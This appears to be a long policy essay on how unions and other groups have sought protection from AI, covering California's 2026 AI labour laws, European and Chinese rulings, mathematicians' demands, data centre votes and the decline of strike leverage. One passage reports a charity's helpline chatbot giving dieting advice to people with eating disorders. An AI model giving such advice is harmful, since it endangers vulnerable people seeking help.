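*In the Interest of Others* (2013), by the political scientists John Ahlquist and Margaret Levi, examines unions whose members made sacrifices for people they would never meet. One was the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, whose San Francisco members refused to unload South African cargo for eleven days in 1984 to protest apartheid. The Teamsters, like the longshore union, won good contracts in the mid-twentieth century, but their leaders seldom asked members to make such sacrifices.

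Ahlquist and Levi argue that the difference came more from how the unions worked than from who joined them. The longshoremen's early leaders had strong political commitments. They earned members' trust by winning good contracts, kept their own salaries modest, and let members debate and vote on political action. Over time, members came to see a wider group of people as sharing their fate. On this account, a narrow union can make unselfish demands, but only if it has already built the necessary trust and habits.

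The same union had given its B men no share of the automation fund in 1960. Members lost some time and pay by refusing South African cargo, but they did not have to share a fixed sum with outsiders. The union's example is therefore more encouraging for a campaign on surveillance or government use of AI than for one about dividing compensation.

### Weak unions where AI is strongest

American unions are weakest in many of the jobs where people use AI most. In early 2025, Anthropic found that 37% of conversations with Claude involved tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employed about 3% of American workers. About 3% of the people in those occupations belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Union membership was under 10% among office and administrative staff and between 1% and 2% in finance, compared with about a third in teaching and library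 work.

The people who write American labour's demands on AI mostly represent teachers, public employees, drivers and builders. They have less immediate reason than programmers to fight over AI, but this might also make them less tempted to accept a payment that covers only one exposed occupation.

The mismatch can be avoided. In Sweden, office workers and professionals are more likely than manual workers to belong to a union. In France, only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly everyone. French clerical staff therefore already have an agreement that unions could extend to cover AI, even if their own office has no union members.

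Two American think tanks propose ways to extend protection to more workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls on Congress to make it easier to form unions and bargain. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* recommends bargaining for whole industries, along with boards that set minimum standards. California has had such a board for fast food since 2024, although few workers in the industry belong to a union. A board for call centres could require every company to let callers speak to a person, so that no employer could undercut the others by removing its staff.

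### What mathematicians want

Mathematicians have little bargaining power as employees of AI companies, and their main public demands have not been about pay. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because the goal is understanding and a solution is only a proxy for it.

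Thousands of mathematicians have also signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. AI companies don't follow it. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

The loss these mathematicians describe would be diffuse. If an AI system proves a theorem in a way that nobody understands, the public still gets a true result and whatever engineers can build with it. But fewer people may be able to explain the result to students, spot when someone misapplies it, or judge which question to ask next. Most citizens would never notice, so mathematicians may be the only people able to object on their behalf. Guilds similarly argued that only masters could judge the quality of cloth, and they used that argument to keep competitors out.

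One way to separate the two motives is to ask what mathematicians would still demand if they all had a guaranteed salary for life. A demand about pay would lose most of its point, but a demand for understanding would not. The Fields medallists are probably not motivated by pay, since their careers are already secure, although they could lose prestige if machines solve the problems that made mathematicians famous. The demand for credit is harder to judge. Universities hire and promote people largely for their papers, so young mathematicians need credit to earn a salary. But readers also need to know who will answer for mistakes, and authorship shows them. A journal could serve that purpose by requiring a named person to vouch for each proof, while stating when an AI system had found it.

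How a profession uses the technology is also evidence of its motives. About half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI by late November 2026, according to Quanta, so mathematicians are not trying to keep AI out the way the ribbon makers' guilds tried to keep out machines. A harder test would be an AI system that explained proofs better than human lecturers could. Anyone whose main concern was understanding should welcome such a system, even if universities then hired fewer mathematicians.

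The medallists have some leverage, because AI companies use famous problems to show what their models can do, and respected mathematicians can refuse to treat a solution as a triumph. This leverage may be small if a solved problem impresses investors regardless of what mathematicians think.

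## What AI protections won so far cover, and for whom

Unions can ask legislators to make employers behave differently, whereas mathematicians can only ask AI companies to do so voluntarily. In 2026 a group of unions got nine AI bills through California's legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of them (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). The sponsors, amendments and final wording are public, so these laws are a good test of whether organised workers win anything for other people.

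Newsom had vetoed several of the unions' AI bills in 2025, but the unions had political leverage because many people expect him to run for president in 2028. Labour leaders told him his decisions on the nine bills would affect their support. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that he signed the last of the nine on 30 September 2026, his final day to act on bills before he leaves office in January.

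### Dismissal by software

SB 947, which supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect in July 2027. Its final text, reproduced in *SB 947* (2026) on the legislation-tracking website GovBuddy, covers automated decision systems, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgement. Employers may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, they must have a person corroborate the decision, for example from personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

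The main sponsor was the state's labour federation, whose unions have 2.3 million members, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The law covers nearly all of California's about 18 million public and private employees, so roughly seven in eight of the people it protects don't belong to the federation's unions.

Union members could even end up with less protection than employees without a union, because a union contract can waive the law if it includes its own protection from management by algorithm. A union could accept weak protection in exchange for higher pay, whereas nobody could make that trade for employees without a union.

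One of the law's two obvious weaknesses is that the reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a warehouse's sensors wrongly record an employee as idle, a reviewer who relies on that record may confirm the error. The experiments on automation bias suggest that whether reviewers catch such errors depends on how much time and independence they have.

The other weakness is that the penalty is only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes an hour of a manager's time at $60, skipping it saves money unless the chance of getting caught is above 12%. The state can also seek damages in court, which would make skipping reviews riskier for a large employer than the $500 penalty implies.

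### What changed after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he shared the bill author's concerns but considered its rules too broad. The law firm Crowell & Moring says he also objected to its "unfocused notification" requirements, and the law firm Fisher Phillips says he thought it overlapped with new rules from the state's privacy agency. McNerney rewrote the bill to meet these objections. The table compares the final text with the version of SB 7 in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025).

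| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days before a new system starts | None |
| Job applicants | Employer must tell them if it uses a system in hiring | No right to know |
| List of systems in use | Employer must keep one | None |
| Customer ratings | Can't be the only or main input | No limit |
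| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description |
| Human review | Reviewer considers the output and any other relevant information | Reviewer must corroborate the output, or the employer can't use it |
| State Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |

SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 in almost every respect, but its rule on human review is stricter. Under SB 7, a reviewer who found no other evidence could still have let the dismissal go ahead.

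Some of the cuts came during 2026. Legislators first removed workers' right to sue for damages and later replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout the bill, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The bill also lost an appeals process, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the labour federation, said the bill should have been stronger.

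The change from "worker" to "employee" left out many rideshare and delivery drivers, because companies treat them as contractors. An app assigns their work, scores them and can block them from working, so software manages them more directly than it manages almost anyone else. Job applicants also lost their protection, so the law does not help young people whom an automated system rejects.

### Customers, patients and students

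California's AB 1609, which gives callers the right to speak to a person, passed with the sponsorship of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff. Unions supported the bill because they feared that chatbots would displace workers, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was concerned about customers stuck in "chatbot purgatory". The union's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California* gives both reasons.

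The right is weaker than the union's summary suggests. The bill originally required companies to provide a person within five minutes, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), requires a good-faith effort to do so within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day. It applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and exempts hospitals' dealings with patients and services that offer a free version. Customers can't sue, but public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

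The law doesn't require the person who answers to have any power to solve the problem or to be in California, so a company could comply with staff in Manila or Cebu. If it does, an American union will have helped protect the jobs of workers abroad who had no say in the law, perhaps without saving the jobs its own members wanted to keep.

AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association sponsored, makes licensed professionals rather than AI responsible for clinical decisions. Nurses keep their authority and patients keep someone accountable for their care, so it is hard to separate the profession's protection from the public's.

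Two education laws required much less of employers. SB 928, which Newsom signed in August, requires every course at California State University to have a human instructor of record, and requires librarians, counsellors and coaches to be human too. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026) is under 400 words long, and the Assembly passed it 74 to 0. It explicitly lets staff use AI to help provide services to students. A university could therefore name one professor as the instructor for 1,000 students and have AI tutors do most of the teaching. The university would still need a professor, but the law would not protect the number of such jobs or how much contact students have with a teacher.

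The faculty union behind SB 928 had political resources that students lack. It has given at least $3.4 million to candidates for state office since 2020, according to Local News Matters (2026). It had also filed charges with the state's labour board over bots at Sacramento State that it said were replacing some of its members' work.

AB 2148, signed in June, makes a similar rule for public schools. It defines school staff and contractors as natural persons, according to the summary in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026). Its sponsor, a teachers' union, had begun with a much broader bill. One version would have stopped schools and colleges from requiring educators to use educational technology, or from using AI-generated information to discipline them (Assembly Committee on Education, *AB 2148*, 2026). Legislators dropped these parts because of doubts about how they would work in practice, Local News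 Matters (2026) reports.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists three more laws from the September package. SB 951 requires employers to give workers more information about layoffs that AI causes, and requires the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring. The study could help count the young people who never get a first job. The other two laws protect employees' privacy, whether or not AI threatens their jobs. AB 1331 bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and AB 1883 stops employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions and from collecting data about their brain activity.

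### Do rules that give workers a say fare worse?

Newsom vetoed two bills from the unions' slate, SB 903 and AB 2575. SB 903 was the ban on replacing therapists with AI. AB 2575 would have stopped employers from punishing staff who care for patients solely because they overrode an AI recommendation. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) shows that a hospital couldn't have avoided the rule by requiring staff to defer to the software. If the AI harmed a patient, neither its developer nor the hospital could have argued that a nurse's failure to override it ended their liability. National Nurses United (2026) wanted the liability provision to stop companies from using health workers as scapegoats, a danger Ben Green had also described.

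AB 2575 would have strengthened the right to make the final decision under AB 1979 by protecting nurses from discipline for using it. Existing whistleblower laws may protect them in some cases, but AB 2575 would have covered ordinary disagreements about treatment.

This looks like a pattern in which legislators accept limits on employers but resist giving workers powers of their own, though the nine bills alone can't establish it. If Newsom had picked two of the nine at random to veto, there would have been a 22% chance that AB 2575 was one of them. SB 903 also counts against the pattern, because it would have restricted companies but given workers no say. Both vetoed bills concerned health care, so cost or opposition from hospitals might explain the vetoes better.

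The amendments are stronger evidence. SB 947 lost its appeals process and its right to sue, and the 30 days' notice in SB 7 was never restored. Teachers lost the right to refuse educational technology but kept a rule that a school employee must be human. In each case, workers lost provisions that would have let them act for themselves and mostly kept limits that someone else enforces.

Employers have a reason to prefer bans on specific uses to a right to refuse or delay new systems. They need to estimate the cost of a ban on bathroom cameras only once. The cost of a right to refuse or delay is harder to estimate, because workers can use it against systems that nobody has invented yet. This also makes the right more valuable to workers as a source of influence.

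The dispute over AB 2656, a bill sponsored by an association of law enforcement unions, was about this kind of burden. The bill would require public agencies to give unions 45 days' notice before buying, developing or using AI for work within their members' jobs. While it was still before the legislature, two lawyers who advise public employers argued in Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (May 2026) that agencies already have to bargain over major changes, and that the notice would mainly delay decisions. The bill's outcome is less clear than those of the nine bills, so it adds little to the comparison.

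Other states have not settled the question either. A New Jersey bill would let workers and unions challenge automated systems and give public employees a voice when AI threatens their jobs, according to the campaign for it, FAIR Act NJ (2026). It had not passed by the end of September. New York's legislature passed an AI Labor Information Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late August, when the New York State Senate published *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The act would give the public no new power to act on the information it collects, but it would make listed companies and those with more than 50 employees report each year the jobs lost to AI and the posts left empty because of it. The reports of empty posts might reveal some of the hiring losses that dismissal figures miss.

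### New York's rules for state agencies

New York has also tried to protect public employees and the people they serve in one law, the LOADinG Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2024. The version the legislature first passed required human review and regular assessments for automated systems that agencies used in ways that affected people's benefits, rights or safety. It also barred agencies from using AI to dismiss state employees, cut their hours or take over their existing duties.

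The combination makes political sense because public employees' unions had a strong reason to support the bill, and people who depend on state benefits could gain from that support. The two parts could also make each other more effective, since a caseworker who keeps her job can question a decision that looks wrong.

But the employees' protection, which had organised defenders, held up better than the public's. In February 2025 Hochul signed amendments that wrote the job protection into the civil service law. The amended law protects the public mainly through disclosure, in an inventory of the AI systems that agencies use. An inventory is useful to journalists and advocates, but someone who has lost a benefit needs a review of that decision.

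### Voices and faces

Likeness laws have spread much further beyond the people who first wanted them. Tennessee has protected people's names and images since 1984, partly in response to disputes over Elvis Presley's estate. After AI imitations of singers became common, the music industry campaigned for the ELVIS Act of March 2024, which extended this protection to voices. The right belongs to every individual, including people who have never sung in public. The act also allows lawsuits against anyone who distributes a tool made mainly to imitate people without permission.

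The federal NO FAKES bill would likewise give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Record companies and the actors' union both support it, and the White House has offered it as part of a trade for overriding state AI laws. In 2025 Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to let anyone object to a realistic AI imitation of their face, voice or body, with exceptions for satire and parody. It also proposed separate protection for performers.

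Musicians lose almost nothing when a law covers everybody. A schoolteacher's right to her own voice doesn't reduce what a singer can charge, so this protection is the kind of benefit that Oliver and Marwell thought a large group could share easily. A law for musicians alone would also have to define "musician", and the public is more likely to support a law that also protects children from fake videos.

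But a famous singer gets more from the right than other people do, because she can sell licences and afford to sue. If a fake advertisement with the teacher's voice causes $5,000 of harm and a lawsuit costs $20,000, the teacher will seldom have good reason to sue, although she may be able to use the right to get a website to take the advertisement down. Like the Hollywood actors' contract, the right also doesn't stop a publisher from replacing an audiobook narrator with a synthetic voice that resembles nobody's.

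### Laws and rulings in Europe and China

Spanish delivery riders won a protection that also covers workers in other industries. After years of disputes over whether riders were employees, the government agreed a law with the main unions and employers' associations in 2021. The law presumes that riders for delivery apps are employees. It also gives works councils in every industry a right to know the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The right covers only information, and workplaces without employee representatives can't use it.

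The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work covers the people whom California left out. A person, not software, must decide whether to suspend or end a platform worker's account, even if the worker is self-employed. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review. Companies may not process data about workers' emotional state or use data to predict whether they will take collective action. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, so the rules' practical effect is still uncertain.

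In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, enforced a consultation right that French employees already had. It ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because the company had begun using them before it finished consulting its works council. The council could delay the tools but not veto them. The ruling shows that rules giving workers a say can work where they predate AI, so the difficulty in California may be winning such rights for the first time.

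In China, protection has come without independent unions, which the state doesn't allow. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who had collected map data until his employer switched to AI and dismissed him. The employer relied on a law that permits dismissal after a major change in circumstances. An arbitration panel ruled that the dismissal was unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice. The company should first have tried to retrain the man, move him or renegotiate his contract.

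The Beijing case does not bind other panels, though authorities publish such cases as guidance. The case is evidence against the idea that only organised groups win protection from AI. But a government can protect people's wages because it wants stability, without giving them more influence over what it does.

### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

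These losses are concentrated in one place, and residents have leverage because the developer needs their land. They also don't need allies in the state capital if local law lets them vote on the project. It is less clear that a town's victory helps anyone outside it.

Suppose 20 towns each have a suitable site and developers want to build five data centres. If three towns ban them, developers can still build all five, and each remaining town's chance of getting one rises from 25% to 29%. The total falls only when more than 15 towns have bans. Before that point, scarcer sites may help the remaining towns bargain for less noise or higher tax payments. But a town that can't afford to refuse the tax revenue may end up with a project its richer neighbours rejected.

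Local opposition can lead developers to move or change data centre projects. In 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after such opposition, and said it would look for another site in the region. That year the city council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for another large project. The developer continued on the same land, outside the city, but changed the cooling system to use much less water.

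A ban can also fail to protect the town that passes it, because a data centre that moves 50 miles away but stays on the same electricity grid may still affect the town's bills. Statewide rules are harder to avoid, although a developer can still choose another state. California passed several such rules in 2026 to limit data centres' effects on utility costs and the environment, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

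Few of the voters' complaints were about what the data centres would be used for. A town that refuses a data centre has used its explicit influence successfully, but its translators will still compete with AI that runs elsewhere, and its residents will have no more say than before in how the government uses AI.

### Coverage compared

The table sorts the main measures by who sought them, whom they cover and what they protect. Some entries simplify a mixture of motives.

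| Measure | Who sought it | People covered | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947, California | Labour federation, Teamsters | Nearly all employees, but not contractors or applicants | Income, with a limited right to information |
| AB 1609, California | Communications union | Customers of large companies | Access to a person, and some call-centre jobs |
| AB 1979, California | Nurses' union | Patients and licensed staff | Professional judgement |
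| SB 928 and AB 2148, California | Faculty and teachers' unions | Staff, and indirectly students | Jobs, and some contact with teachers |
| SB 951, California | Labour federation | Workers facing layoffs | Information |
| AB 1331 and AB 1883, California | Labour federation, Teamsters | Employees | Privacy |
| LOADinG Act, New York | Legislators, with union support | State employees, and people affected by agencies' decisions | Jobs, and some public oversight |
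| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | Music industry | Every individual | Control over voice and likeness |
| Riders' law, Spain | Unions, the government and employers' associations | Riders, and employees with works councils | Income, and a right to information |
| Platform work directive, EU | European Commission, with union support | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Income, and some say |
| Nanterre ruling, France | A works council | One company's employees | A say |
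| Beijing ruling, China | One dismissed worker | That worker, and perhaps others later | Income |
| Data centre votes, United States | Residents | The towns that voted | Bills, water and air, and a say over land |

Most of these laws cover people outside the groups that sought them, unlike the contracts and settlements that screenwriters, actors and authors won. A contract normally binds only its parties, but a legislature usually has to describe a class of people, and a law that covers every "employee" or "individual" is easier to defend than one that covers only Teamsters. This pattern supports the idea that protection spreads more easily when its legal form is general. Groups that go to a legislature also need other people's votes, so they may broaden their demands before they start.

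The protections cover income, privacy and information much more widely than they cover influence. The strongest rights to have a say belong to employees in a particular workplace or residents of a particular town. Only New York's law deals directly with how a state treats its citizens, and the amendments weakened that part. None of the measures makes a government depend more on ordinary people.

Except for some measures that legislators weakened, the table lists only victories, so it can't show how often groups win or how often they seek narrow rules and fail. California also has unusually powerful unions, and its governor had a personal reason to please them. Another researcher might classify some laws differently, for example by treating a right to speak to a person as a small form of influence.

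The biggest uncertainty is how the newest laws will work in practice, because employers have yet to test most of them in court. The first real test of California's rule on dismissals will come after July 2027, when employees can ask what data led to their dismissal and employers will have to show that a person corroborated it.

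## How long workers' bargaining power will last

California's dismissal rule will face its first tests in 2027, and by then AI will probably do more of the work of the people the rule protects. Much of what workers have won from employers depends on the threat of a strike, which hurts an employer only if the work can't go on without the strikers. *US labour unions fight to contain AI disruption* (The Star, 2025) quotes an organiser in an Amazon union who called withholding labour "one of our only tools to improve our lives". Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives to workers. If that is right, people with concentrated losses have limited time to win rules that protect everyone.

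### Pressure that peaks before the harm

Suppose a strike costs an employer $500,000 a day in lost business and costs the strikers $100,000 a day in pay. If managers can use AI to keep 60% of the business going, the employer loses $200,000 a day. If they can keep 80% going, it loses $100,000, the same as the strikers, and it can probably hold out longer. The AI only has to keep enough of the business running until the strike fund is empty, even if it isn't good enough to replace anyone permanently.

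As AI spreads, more people have a reason to resist, but each of them has less power to do so. The table uses invented numbers to show how these two trends might combine. Leverage is 1 if an employer can't operate without its workers and 0 if their absence would make no difference to it.

| Stage | Workers AI has harmed | Leverage per worker | Pressure (harm × leverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
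| Two | 15% | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| Three | 35% | 0.4 | 14 |
| Four | 60% | 0.1 | 6 |

Pressure peaks at stage three, although AI harms far more people at stage four. If leverage fell to 0.5 at stage two, 0.15 at stage three and 0.05 at stage four, pressure would peak at stage two instead, at 7.5. Pressure keeps growing as long as the number of people harmed rises by a larger factor than leverage falls. With the original figures for the earlier stages, it would keep growing through stage four if leverage at that stage were above about 0.23. At 0.3, for example, it would reach 18.

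The table counts only workers whom AI has already harmed. If all workers acted at stage one, pressure would be 100 × 0.9 = 90, far higher than at any later stage. But that would require people to strike over losses they only expect, and the Spanish survey suggested that most workers didn't expect any.

Leverage may also fall unevenly. A port that has automated its cranes may still need 30 technicians, who could stop the whole port, as coal miners once stopped factories. Each technician would then have more leverage than a docker had. However, the port could buy off 30 people cheaply, so anyone else may gain little from their leverage.

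### Why wages may give a late warning

Wages could mislead people about how much time they have. Kulveit and colleagues expect wages to rise for a while before collapsing, an idea they took from Korinek and Suh's economic model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The model simulates the approach to artificial general intelligence, which Korinek and Suh define as AI that can perform every task people can.

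The model divides work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Production needs a mixture of tasks, so cheap machine work at first makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages rise. But displaced workers also crowd into those remaining tasks. Eventually there are too few to employ everyone, people compete directly with machines, and pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

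People stay scarce enough to avoid this as long as

Φ / (1 − Φ) < K / L,

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and L is the amount of labour. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with Φ at 0.61 and K/L at 4.6, so the left side is about 1.6 and wages are safe. If nobody invested in more capital, the limit would come when machines could do 82% of tasks, and the model's equations imply that wages would then be about 64% below their starting level. Investment raises K and postpones the limit, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment.

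The effect on wages depends on the speed of automation. If machines take over about 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages keep rising. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation lowers wages quickly, but some tasks stay difficult for machines, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year.

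In the 20-year scenario, workers are hardest to replace while their pay is still rising, when most have little reason to strike. Current pay data can't rule this scenario out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had hardly moved even in occupations exposed to AI, which would fit both steady growth and the early years of a path that ends in collapse.

Workers would keep some leverage even if wages collapsed, because a wage reflects only what an employer would lose if one worker left. In Korinek and Suh's model, production needs at least some of every task, so if everyone refused to do the tasks that machines can't, output would stop however low wages had fallen. Such a strike would be hard to sustain, since many people would be willing to take the strikers' places.

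### AI during strikes

Employers have already started to use AI during strikes. In December 2024, nearly 500 journalists at *The Guardian* went on strike over the sale of its sister newspaper, *The Observer*. The communication scholar Bucy writes that managers allegedly used ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and write photo descriptions for screen readers. The strikers found some of the headlines "weird", according to Vogt and Subasinghe, lawyers who work for international labour organisations. The sale went ahead, but AI probably made little difference, because managers could have written the headlines themselves.

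A month earlier, software staff at *The New York Times* had gone on strike during the week of the US presidential election, and the head of the AI company Perplexity had publicly offered the newspaper his services. He later said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacements for staff, but Vogt and Subasinghe point out that technical support was the strikers' job.

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff after they tried to form a union, and the charity then tried to replace the helpline with a chatbot, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Can the Fight Against AI Revitalize the US Labor Movement*. It soon had to withdraw the chatbot, which had given dieting advice to people with eating disorders. The staff lost their jobs even though they were hard to replace well.

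Some workers have gone on strike before AI could do their work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes a one-day strike at the news organisation ProPublica in April 2026, partly over how AI might use its journalists' work. The union's chair said managers had so far been cautious with the technology. Futurism's *Human Touch* reports that 2,400 mental health workers in northern California struck for 24 hours because they feared the health company Kaiser Permanente would replace them with AI, which the company denied. One social worker said unlicensed staff following a script now did screening calls that clinicians used to handle. If AI helps less qualified people do a job, an employer has more potential replacements during a strike, even if AI can't do the job by itself.

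American law gives strikers limited protection against being replaced by machines. Since 1938, the Supreme Court has let employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, but it has never decided whether the replacement can be a machine. In *Automation as Retaliation*, Gantt argues that courts should presume that an employer who automates strikers' jobs is punishing them. The employer could rebut this presumption, for example by proving that it had started to automate before the strike. If it argued that the strike had made human workers more expensive than machines, Gantt would require specific evidence of those costs.

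International standards are stricter. A committee of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, treats hiring people to break a strike as a serious violation of workers' rights, with narrow exceptions such as essential services. The committee has not yet considered a case about AI, but Vogt and Subasinghe argue that the same principle should apply to it. But a ban on using AI to replace strikers would not stop an employer from automating the work a year before its union contract expires.

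### How much time is left

AI companies publish some of the best evidence on how fast AI is taking over skilled work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

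If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work kept growing at the same rate, it would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. This extrapolates from two data points, and AI research is far from typical work because most of it happens on computers and the staff build the tools for themselves.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. An advance that would have taken four years at the old pace would then take about two, with a range of about 17 months to three years eight months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck over the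 next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster research doesn't mean employers can already do without people. In a November 2026 test described in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

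AI researchers may be losing leverage faster than anyone else. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and within days it did. Staff with that much power could also refuse to build a surveillance system, for example. But a threat to leave would be weaker at a company where AI led most of the research.

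Forecasters disagree about how soon other workers will be in that position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. The two dates are for different events, since AI could outperform every expert years before employers had reorganised their work around it or built enough robots. Even Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, so a union that counted on having until 2040 would be taking a considerable risk.

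Unions on three-year contracts will probably negotiate once or twice more by the end of 2030, and four or five times by 2040. The East Coast dockworkers' contract lasts until September 2030. If Patel's forecast is right, AI will have overtaken most human experts by the time the dockworkers next negotiate, though perhaps not the workers who lash containers. Laws can also take years to pass. California's unions needed two years and two bills to get their dismissal rule, and federal regulation of tobacco came nearly five years after the tobacco buyout.

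A reasonable guess is that strikes by people who work entirely on computers will lose much of their force within two to five years. Nurses, electricians and dockworkers probably have longer, perhaps ten years or more. Computer workers have the more urgent reason to act, but in the United States very few of them belong to unions.

### The case for waiting

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. At stage two of the illustration, AI has harmed 15% of workers, too few to win an election alone. By stage four it has harmed 60%, who could win one without striking. On this view, general protection is most likely after the losses have spread.

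A later coalition might also ask for more general rules. A fund for translators can satisfy translators, but no narrow payment would satisfy a third of the workforce, and Olson's arithmetic suggests that a group this large would bear much of the cost of any selfish demand. Early campaigns therefore have more leverage but may seek narrower protection. Yet even if many people lose out, they won't necessarily act together. They would have to agree that AI was responsible, and the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues suggests that warnings about jobs don't make people more willing to act.

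Early rules can also protect the wrong jobs. In 1937 American railways agreed with the unions to keep a fireman in the cab of most diesel locomotives, even though the job was designed for steam engines and a diesel has no fire to tend. The unions defended these jobs for years, saying a second person made trains safer, and the railways could not remove most of them until Congress imposed arbitration in 1963. AI rules may become outdated much faster. Within three years of the 2023 actors' contract, the union was discussing new terms for synthetic performers.

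*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) similarly concludes that policy has to be able to adapt, because Korinek and Suh's scenarios differ so much. But this uncertainty is a weak reason to do nothing now, because a rule can give people a say without naming particular jobs or technologies, as the consultation right in the Nanterre case did.

The main reply to the argument about votes is that votes have force partly because the state needs its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need. They add that a government could use AI to predict protests and stop them before they grow.

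History only partly supports this reply. Since 1870, the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny men the vote because of their race. But Louisiana used literacy tests, property requirements and other rules to cut its number of registered Black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The state's planters still depended heavily on Black workers, but this did not protect those workers' votes. Economic leverage did help Southern Black citizens regain effective voting rights in the 1960s, after a movement that included boycotts of buses and shops, but they also had help from the federal government.

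Votes will probably stay effective for longer than strikes. Taxes on labour still provide over half of EU tax revenue, and governments need police officers, soldiers and clerks. There may therefore be several years when AI can replace most striking office workers but no government can manage without its citizens. Those years could matter more than the present for winning protection for everyone, if voters use them to secure their influence as well as their incomes.

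### Which protections last

People who expect to lose bargaining power should ask for something they can keep without it. Acemoglu and Robinson gave this as the reason to demand a vote instead of a payment, and it also applies to choosing between kinds of legal protection.

Contracts are the most fragile, because they expire. In the United States, an employer usually has to keep most of an old contract's terms while it negotiates a new one, but if talks deadlock it can impose its final offer. The union can then accept the offer or strike, so keeping an AI clause depends on its ability to strike effectively. In Germany, an expired agreement's terms normally keep applying to existing members until a new agreement replaces them, although new recruits may not get them. A union whose leverage is falling should prefer a long contract. The writers and actors had a good reason to want shorter ones,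 which let them update the terms as the technology changes, but they also have to win the same protection again every few years.

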